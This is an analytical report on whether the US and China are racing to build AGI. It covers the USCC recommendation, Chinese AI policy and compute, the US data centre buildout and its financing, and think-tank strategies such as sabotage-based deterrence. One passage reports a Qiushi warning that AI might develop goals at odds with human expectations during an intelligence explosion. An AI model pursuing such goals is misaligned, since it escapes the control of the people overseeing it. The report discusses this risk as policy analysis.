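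Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters on the day of the report that China was "racing towards AGI", and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The historical claim is reasonable, but it concerns using a technology rather than inventing it. A country could be first in this sense by spreading AI through its factories and armed forces faster than anyone else. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which could have expected to benefit from a large government programme.

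Helberg and Kuiken added a named rival and a reward for being first, both of which the recommendation lacks. Neither of them argued in these interviews that the winner's lead would last.

### What the commission knew about Chinese AGI

On the day the report came out, Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched it for evidence that China was racing to AGI. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

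The commissioners judged that the United States and China were "neck and neck" in technology, with the leader varying by field, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. They also wrote that China planned to use AI against weaknesses in the American armed forces, had invested heavily in training AI, and published more AI research articles than the United States. These points support the claim that the two countries compete in AI, but they don't show that China was trying to build AGI.

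Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, though they don't affect whether AGI matters. His more serious complaint was that the commission's two-part definition of AGI combined different goals, a system "as good as" people and one that surpasses the best of them at everything. An official paying contractors to reach AGI would need to know which one counted.

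Lovely based his view of China's intentions partly on the State Council's 2017 plan, whose goals he thought looked like ordinary industrial growth. A seven-year-old document is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in late 2024. His argument about the commission was stronger. The commission has a staff that studies China all year, and if it had found public evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, it would presumably have cited it next to its most dramatic recommendation.

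Kuiken's case did not depend on such evidence. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than expected. When he repeated this to Axios in February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that startled many Americans.

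Kuiken's rule would have helped with the Soviet atomic bomb. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably get one in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. The rule would have done harm during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, which Lovely recalls. American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles, but the Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental ones. The rule also can't justify Helberg's statement, which was about what China was already doing.

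### What Chinese plans say

China's most detailed AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. Transformer reports that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ policy of 2015, it aims to spread a technology across many industries, in this case to help an economy with an ageing population. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030.

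The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026. VandeHei counted 52 mentions of AI in it, about five times as many as in the previous plan, and it has a chapter on computing power. The planners promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". They gave no number or date for AGI, though Chinese planners usually attach both to things they are committed to, as they did with the 90% target.

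*Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is the standard Chinese translation of AGI, but Transformer points out that it means something closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than superhuman ability. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it the next month. Chinese leaders probably meant systems like GPT-4, which had been released weeks earlier, though the term alone doesn't establish this. If they meant AGI, they endorsed the goal more than a year before the USCC did.

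Specialists on Chinese policy mostly agree that the state is not pursuing AGI. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal was to put AI to use, not to build AGI. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most of the government's influential advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and see current methods as a promising step that probably won't be enough. Two of China's best-known scientists, Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award, and Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, also argue that real AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world. A government that shared their view would fund robotics before a giant data centre.

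These sources overlap, since Transformer quotes Chan and shares research with Ó hÉigeartaigh. But the analysts rely largely on published Chinese documents, which anyone who reads Chinese can check.

### Money and chips

A state that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably gather its best chips in one place, because a company with a small share of them can't do the largest training runs. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do so, which is good evidence that China has no AGI Manhattan Project. By the same standard, the American government isn't racing either, because the country's chips also belong to competing companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reach roughly this conclusion, writing that the race to AGI is "being run between U.S. companies".

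Those companies spend far more than their Chinese competitors. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, had raised about $2 billion in all, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

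State plans narrow the gap somewhat. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, writing for a small trade site, reports that the industry ministry has a target for national AI computing capacity, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. If those figures are right, China would be spending about $106 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what the four American companies planned for 2026 alone. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, so the target can also be set against the largest training systems of 2026, which perform about 10^21:

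9,800 × 10^18 ÷ 10^21 ≈ 10.

If both figures count operations in the same way, China would have the equivalent of about ten such systems across the whole country in 2030. This is a serious industrial programme, but a small one for a country that expects whoever builds AGI first to dominate the world.

But China's low spending may reflect its limits more than its intentions. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. He complained that this let the Americans pour resources into next-generation research. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips, and Huawei's are worse. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make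 little sense for laboratories in that position. Spreading AI widely suits a country short of chips, and China's leaders might choose a different strategy if they had more.

How many chips Chinese firms will have depends partly on US policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. If the US government lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the big cloud companies, the United States would have seven times as much compute as they do at its peak advantage in 2027, and three to five times as much by 2030. If it strictly enforces export controls, the United States would have twelve times as much in 2027 and could have five to seventeen times as much by 2030, depending on how many chips China manages to make. Electricity is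 a smaller obstacle for China. VandeHei cites a BloombergNEF estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years.

### What Chinese companies want

The best evidence that anyone in China is racing to AGI comes from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing it. They could be using the word to attract investors and engineers, as American executives sometimes do, but their recent plans are more specific. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Bostrom's and Aschenbrenner's arguments both depend on AI that does AI research, so a company working on that is pursuing the ability that matters most to the case for racing, whatever it means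 by AGI.

One observer, jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Alibaba is at least a partial exception, since its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

These companies are also close behind the leaders. VandeHei puts the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones in September 2026, which he calls the consensus of most experts he talks to, though he admits that nobody has a reliable way to measure it. Half a year is less than the difference in hardware would suggest. Take Aschenbrenner's estimate that compute and better algorithms together improve AI as much as a tenfold increase in compute each year. Half a year is then worth a factor of about three:

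10^0.5 ≈ 3.2.

If Lin is right that Chinese laboratories have ten to a hundred times less compute, they are compensating for a further factor of roughly 3 to 30 in some other way. His figure probably includes the chips that laboratories use for research and for serving customers, which would explain part of that factor. More efficient training and rented or smuggled chips may explain more of it.

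Copying also explains some of China's progress. In a joint investigation published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Developers can extract capabilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently, but it requires a better model to learn from. A laboratory that relied on it could stay half a year behind indefinitely and never be able to take the lead. The committee's finding therefore suggests that China is less likely to reach AGI first, but more likely to reach it soon after the United States.

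The committee also found that Beijing uses policy support and state capital to encourage companies to publish their models' weights, in order to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. This is evidence that the state wants market share, but a government that expected AGI to bring lasting military dominance would have a strong reason to keep its best models to itself.

### Secrecy, and signs of change in 2026

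A secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan, and outsiders have limited means of finding one. Kuiken led a USCC delegation to China in July 2026, the commission's first visit in seven years, and complained afterwards that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news report. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, said in the same report that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy and has little to gain from letting technology executives talk to it frankly.

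Some parts of a crash programme would still be hard to hide. Chips would move from many companies to one, leading researchers would stop publishing, and the best models would no longer be free to download. The last of these changes may be starting. In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Chinese officials may be preparing to treat AI as a strategic weapon, or they may only be copying American controls, and we can't tell which from controls they are still considering.

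Chinese officials have also begun to discuss AGI's more extreme possibilities. Transformer had described China's leaders as seeing AI as a general-purpose technology, and quoted the state planning agency comparing it to the steam engine and electricity. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers took the warning as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and the journal didn't call for slower development. Still, the warning goes beyond the view of AI as a technology like electricity. Party theorists who accept that an intelligence explosion is possible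 could decide that China should avoid one, or that it should get there first.

On this evidence, Helberg's statement was wrong about the Chinese state in 2024, as far as anyone can tell from outside, and still unproven at the end of 2026. It was closer to the truth about several Chinese companies, which want AGI and could build it within a year or so of the Americans. For someone who fears a Chinese AGI, that may be reason enough for concern, because a country can reach AGI six months after the leader without its government ever deciding to race. The purpose of an American programme would then be to lengthen the country's lead over companies that partly follow American ones, and some critics argue that racing harder would only persuade Beijing to start racing too.

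### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not created the programme. In February 2025, when Kuiken and Schriver were still presenting the report to legislators and officials, Axios reported that Congress was mostly occupied with its budget bill. Legislators later took smaller steps on AGI, and President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His administration compared the mission to the Manhattan Project but aimed it at scientific research. Helberg joined the administration as an under secretary of state.

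The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission moved on to other subjects. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal to merge the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions, though the order again follows the chapters and so is weak evidence of the commission's priorities. Its most ambitious technology proposal that year, which is stronger evidence, was about quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commissioners as writing that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy" and reports that they also expected the leader to gain asymmetric advantages. They wanted the United States to be first in quantum by 2030. The commission had moved much of the language of the AGI race, including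 a finish line and a prize, to quantum computing.

*Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper by the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its argument was about factories. When Chinese manufacturers adopt open models, they generate industrial data that nobody else has, and companies can use that data to build better AI for industry. Open models also need less compute to deploy. The staff concluded that even successful limits on training chips might not stop China from gaining an advantage this way. If they are right, the United States could reach AGI first and still fall behind in robotics and manufacturing, at least until AGI made up the difference.

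Kuiken adopted a similar position. In August 2026 the commission published a study of how China collects business and machine data that American companies can't copy from the internet. Kuiken, by then vice chair, told Reuters that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation", as quoted in the Chinese report. He and Schriver, who had become chair, had both defended the AGI project in 2025, so a change of leadership doesn't explain the commission's shift from that project to data.

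The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission released its next annual report on 18 November 2026, with 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has two chapters on China's technology ambitions, one about turning data into "assets and ammunition" and the other about China's attempt to control every layer of AI "from wafer to weights". No chapter has AGI in its title.

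## Data centres, power and public money

The USCC wanted Congress to give AI and data centre companies long contracts and priority for scarce equipment. Congress did neither, but between January 2025 and December 2026 Presidents Biden and Trump helped the same companies build, mostly by speeding up permits and leasing out land. Presidents can do both without a new law and at little cost to taxpayers. They relied less on buying computing or AI services (procurement) and on financial support, such as loans and tax breaks.

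### Biden's federal sites

Biden signed his order on AI infrastructure, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. He told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on their land that companies could lease for data centres able to train frontier models. He wanted the data centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

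The companies would pay for everything, including market rent, power lines and the government's own environmental reviews. They would also have to secure enough new clean electricity to match their use hour by hour, protect their model weights to federal standards, and work with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating models developed at the site. Companies could refuse such evaluations under NSM-25. Biden now made them a condition of using federal land, though companies could still avoid them by building on private land.

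In his statement of purpose, Biden cited "competitors who, already, are racing to take the lead", but did not mention China or AGI. He also wanted clean energy, good working conditions and low electricity prices. He promised to avoid "any new costs on American families" in the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025). More than a year later, Trump held a White House ceremony about household bills.

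### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced the Stargate Project with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first investors were those three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. The American government was not among them. Trump publicised the project and, according to Fortune (2025), promised executive orders to make sure the sites had enough energy.

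Trump predicted 100,000 jobs, and OpenAI predicted hundreds of thousands. OpenAI also promised to secure American leadership and protect national security. It did not mention China, but it called the project "critical on the path" to developing AGI.

By September 2025 SoftBank (2025) reported plans for nearly seven gigawatts and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, but much less was running. *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more* reported that two of the eight buildings planned for the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, were operating. The whole campus was to use 1.2 gigawatts, so if all eight buildings are the same size, those two accounted for 0.3 gigawatts.

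Stargate's Abilene campus was still the largest contributor to Texas's data centre construction in 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. The $89.5 billion covers every company building data centres in the state. Even if all of it were Stargate's, it would be 18% of the project's $500 billion, though construction totals may leave out the chips, which cost more than the buildings. In November work was well under way at another Texas campus, Stargate Frontier, which had just received a permit for 620 gas engines. Stargate was therefore being built, but the $500 billion was still an intended total.

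### Permits and the Manhattan Project comparison

On 23 July 2025, the day he published the AI Action Plan, Trump replaced Biden's order with his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order kept the plan to use federal land for data centres but dropped the requirements for clean power and model evaluations. It directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and for the power plants and transmission lines that serve them.

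Trump also told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which "could include" loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. He named no sum and made the order subject to appropriations, so Congress would have to provide any new money. The order made such support easier to give by presuming that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government substantial control over it. The Commerce Department could therefore lend almost $5 billion to a $10 billion data centre, and the loan alone would not normally trigger an environmental review. Trump cited technological dominance, national security and prosperity as his reasons and mentioned neither China nor AGI.

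The Energy Department was already looking for sites, and in April 2025 it listed 16 as possible locations for AI data centres. The department's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* credited Trump's executive orders, while Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025) traced the idea to Biden's order, which had the same target date of late 2027. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan Project". He repeated the comparison in July, when he chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

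The comparison with the Manhattan Project suits Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb, but it doesn't suit the policy, because in the 1940s the government paid for the plants and owned them. The Department of Energy now wanted leases at Oak Ridge to be "solely funded by the applicants", according to its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. The USCC had used the same comparison to ask for federal contracts and funding, whereas Wright used it to attract tenants.

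Progress was slow. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for one gigawatt at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). Nine days later the department announced a privately funded campus at Paducah costing more than $100 billion. It expected the campus to create 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026).

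### One site in numbers

The largest project on federal land is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio, that was not one of the four sites. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a 10-gigawatt data centre with 10 gigawatts of new generation, 9.2 of them from gas. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to reach 10 gigawatts in 2028. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing the campus. OpenAI has leased all of it for 20 years, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI Signs 10 GW Ohio Data Center Lease, Utica Gas Wins Big* (2026).

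Ten gigawatts used continuously comes to about 88 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 2% of American electricity. All the country's data centres together used 4.4% in 2023.

Stargate's partners valued their whole plan at $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion a gigawatt including chips. At that price, Portsmouth would cost:

| Item | Cost | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre and chips, 10 GW | About $500 billion | SB Energy, OpenAI and their investors and suppliers |
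| Gas plant, 9.2 GW | $33 billion | Japan, under a trade deal |
| Transmission | $4.2 billion | Proposed investment with the utility AEP Ohio |
| Total | About $537 billion | |

The US Treasury is not one of the main sources of finance, and Japan's share is Japanese public money. Marcellus Drilling News' *Trump Announces Largest-Ever U.S. Gas-Fired Plant Coming to Ohio* (2026) reports that Tokyo agreed to fund the plant as part of a $550 billion deal in return for lower tariffs. The plant's $33 billion is about 6% of that total. The American contribution is whatever tariff revenue Trump gave up, which nobody can assign to a single project.

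The county may contribute more than Washington. Under terms that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. The company would instead pay $120 million early on and about $5.4 million a year for each of 17 buildings:

$120 million + (17 × $5.41 million × 15 years) ≈ $1.5 billion.

To see what the exemption might be worth, suppose the buildings account for a fifth of the data centre's cost, or $100 billion, and that the normal tax would be 1.5% of their value a year:

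$100 billion × 1.5% × 15 years = $22.5 billion.

Minus the payments, the tax break is worth about $21 billion, or 4% of the project. My two assumptions are rough, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. The county might not collect this money even without the tax break, since SB Energy could build somewhere else. Still, this local tax break could easily be the largest American subsidy in a project that officials present as a national effort.

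The federal government's help consists mainly of land and permits. In June 2026 the project entered FAST-41, a procedure that coordinates federal reviews and publishes a timetable for them. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) calls it a "frontier training AI data center". Officials held a ground-breaking ceremony in March, but Baxtel's *SB Energy* reports that in October the developer had not yet started clearing the land. It expected to start within weeks, while reviews of its wetland permits continued. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) reports that analysts saw more problems than promise in the gas plant.

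The stated reason for the project varied with the audience. SB Energy, the developer, told federal officials in its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* that the data centre would help America win a global technology race. The Department of Energy also promised in a fact sheet to help "win the AI race". At the site, Wright said the investment would "create a lot of jobs". Pike County expects about 2,500 permanent jobs, with an average salary of $110,000. These would matter a great deal to a small rural county, but the investment comes to more than $200 million per job, so jobs can't be the reason for building the campus.

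### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he says that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and needs an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He directs the Energy Department to connect the government's supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, use them to train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. This task is quite different from building AGI. The order names neither AGI nor China, and it provided no money of its own.

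In July 2026, more than 15 agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists work on childhood cancer, the electricity grid, chips, and parts for nuclear weapons. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications.

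It is unclear how much of this is new cash. The White House counted datasets and research facilities among the agencies' contributions, but Mark Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, described the $5 billion as the most that the department's 278 awards could share. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has also had to deny reports that his office was diverting money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

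Genesis is the clearest case in these two years of the government citing a race as its reason for spending public money, but it only partly fits the idea of a race to AGI. Trump describes a contest whose reward is dominance, but he names no threshold that would end it. The money pays for scientists to use AI, not for the data centres that companies use to train frontier models. It is also small compared with what those companies spend. Four of them planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, or about $5 billion every three days.

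Procurement has been smaller still. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the compute roadmap that NSPM-11 ordered in June 2026 might lead to larger purchases. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the government's Genesis Mission.

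### Electricity bills and local opposition

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills. Utilities spread the cost of new lines and power plants across their customers, and extra demand pushes up the wholesale price. If a utility builds a power plant for a data centre that later closes, households may have to pay for the plant even if it is no longer needed.

On 4 March 2026 Trump brought Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI to the White House to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The companies promised to build, bring or buy their own power, pay for new lines, and keep paying whether or not they used the electricity. They also promised to train local workers and to lend their backup generators to the grid in emergencies. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), Trump gives American leadership, jobs and household bills as his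 reasons. He doesn't mention China or AGI, though he warns against becoming "reliant on foreign industries".

The law firm McDermott describes the pledge as nonbinding in *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers*. *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reports that energy market experts doubted the pledge would protect households. They had reason to doubt it, because a company that builds its own gas plant still competes with utilities for gas, turbines and electricians.

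The pledge was also fairly cheap. The Portsmouth gas plant costs about $3.6 billion a gigawatt, compared with $50 billion a gigawatt for the data centre and its chips. Paying for its own power plant therefore adds about 7% to a company's construction costs, which it may gladly accept if the plant lets it open the data centre a year sooner.

In a March 2026 Gallup survey cited by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, 71% of adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, which the map also cites, 54% thought data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Texas, where OpenAI was building the most, paused approvals of gas plants for data centres for two months that autumn. It then approved about five gigawatts in a week, according to Thomas (2026), who tracks such permits in the Cleanview newsletter. But Texans had just elected Gina Hinojosa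 governor after she campaigned on pausing all data centre permits until the state had new safeguards. OpenAI was considering a new name for data centres, according to *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026).

At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Doug Burgum, now the interior secretary, told senators that without more reliable power the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. China is adding generating capacity several times faster than the United States, so the worry has some basis. At the signing of the pledge, Trump and the company heads promised to win the AI race without straining household budgets.

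The race argument is better suited to Congress than to a county meeting. It is a reason for the country to have enough data centres, but not a reason to put one in a particular field in Ohio or to make local families help pay for it. If every county refused on those grounds, they could stop the buildout. But Trump negotiated a promise about electricity bills, which suggests that he didn't expect voters to accept higher ones to beat China.

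### Whether race language caused the buildout

| Measure | Reasons given | Names AGI or China? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, January 2025 | Leading unnamed competitors, security, clean energy, low bills | Neither, in its statement of purpose | Land at market rent, permits |
| Stargate, January 2025 | Leadership, jobs, security | AGI, in OpenAI's text | Publicity, promised help with energy |
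| Permitting order, July 2025 | Dominance, security, prosperity | Neither | Permits, land, possible cash |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | A race for technology dominance, scientific discovery | Neither | Cash for research |
| Ratepayer pledge, March 2026 | Leadership, jobs, bills | Neither | None |

The companies were already trying to expand before the USCC recommended anything. OpenAI was short of chips in 2023, and in early 2024 Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chips and data centres. When Trump announced Stargate, OpenAI wrote that construction in Texas was "currently underway". The companies also took on the financial risk. OpenAI committed to 20 years of rent at Portsmouth, and Nvidia guaranteed part of the rent on the first nine buildings. Nvidia will supply the computers for those buildings, which gives it a commercial reason for the guarantee regardless of competition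 from China.

Construction has also gone fastest where companies needed the least from Washington. Abilene had two buildings running by the autumn of 2025. Nearly a year later, lease negotiations were only starting at the federal site at Savannah River, and the developer at Portsmouth, another federal site, had yet to clear the land. If federal policy had driven the buildout, the federal sites should have been among the first to open.

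Race language probably had more effect on where and how companies will build next. It gave officials a reason to speed up permits and offer old nuclear sites to private tenants. Portsmouth would probably not be getting a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant if Trump had not included it in a trade deal with Japan. These decisions could be important by 2028, when power may limit the companies more than money does.

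Belief in AGI is harder to separate from commercial motives, because some of the companies believe in AGI themselves. OpenAI's sales alone could not have justified $500 billion in January 2025, and its investors were paying partly for the chance that it would build something far more valuable than a chatbot. In that sense a race to AGI helped cause the buildout, but it was mainly a race between companies. So far the companies have wanted to build at least as fast as the government wanted them to. If their investors stopped funding them, a government that really believed it was in a race with China would have a reason to start paying for the data centres itself.

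## Think-tank strategies for an AGI race, 2025 and 2026

The USCC had asked Congress to race to AGI without explaining how, or what to do if China came close to winning. From January 2025, think tanks offered Washington several answers, disagreeing mainly about how much a country would gain by reaching AGI first and how much danger it should accept to do so.

### A plan to win

Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) wanted the United States to win the race outright. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page memo to the president from January 2025, it proposed several simultaneous "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. A general would run a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington. A steering committee, like the one that drove early American work on radar and the atomic bomb in 1940, would have six months to start the programmes.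 A national infrastructure bank would lend to AGI projects and invest in them. The National Security Council would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival had turned against the United States.

The staff wrote that all this could "secure dominance for the next century". They also named China as the rival and AGI as the goal, so the memo meets all four parts of the test for race framing, unlike the USCC's recommendation. But they wrote that AGI comes in levels, with the next one due that year, and compared it to electrification. If AGI arrives gradually and spreads like electricity, there is no obvious moment at which a country wins, and the staff never explained why a lead would last a hundred years.

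They called several moonshots affordable because AGI is "not a pure hardware game". But Stargate's partners were planning to spend $500 billion on one company's data centres. A government that trained its own frontier models would have faced similar costs, though buying access to companies' models could have cost much less.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang published a very different strategy, arguing that a country racing towards superintelligence should expect its rivals to stop it (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

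"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, argues that countries have a reason to stop a rival's project before it reaches superintelligence. If the rival lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate every other country. The other countries could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres. Since every government can work this out, none has much to gain by starting such a project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks and his co-authors agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one country a monopoly on power, but they expect other countries to prevent it.

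*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique in a RAND newsletter, describes MAIM as "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction" with a constant danger of pre-emptive attack. A government practising nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it would have to strike a country that had attacked nobody, because of what it believed was happening inside a data centre.

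Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity, and they doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough. They think a government might still take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But they suggest that AI coding agents may already show the early stages of this self-improvement, so a government waiting for a clear signal might never get one.

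Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that deterrence of this kind could prevent a race. But they worry that if AI projects become very hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left will be a missile attack, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. The American buildout seems to be heading that way, and its data centres may end up vulnerable mainly to the attacks most likely to start a war. Measures that protect model weights from spies also hinder saboteurs, while nobody can hide a ten-gigawatt campus like the one planned at Portsmouth. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, so conventional weapons can clearly reach such sites.

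Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting ways to keep it stable, as Cold War analysts described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. This is a good answer to the charge of warmongering, but it does less to make the strategy credible. Washington and Beijing would each have to believe that the other would risk a war to stop a project that might turn out to be harmless.

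In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the reverse. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whereas MAIM works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. Their aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Rideout is useful whoever reaches AGI first. But if AGI did bring lasting dominance, an American project that nobody could stop would frighten China more than a fragile one.

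### How much first place is worth

In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon explains why he doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power. He argues that nuclear weapons allow a weak country to destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would not change this. A country with AGI would still need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

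A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores more or less simultaneously. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others:

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82.

Even with that accuracy, there would be an 18% chance that at least one weapon survived. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation, and the defender could add decoys. Fearon thinks a country facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

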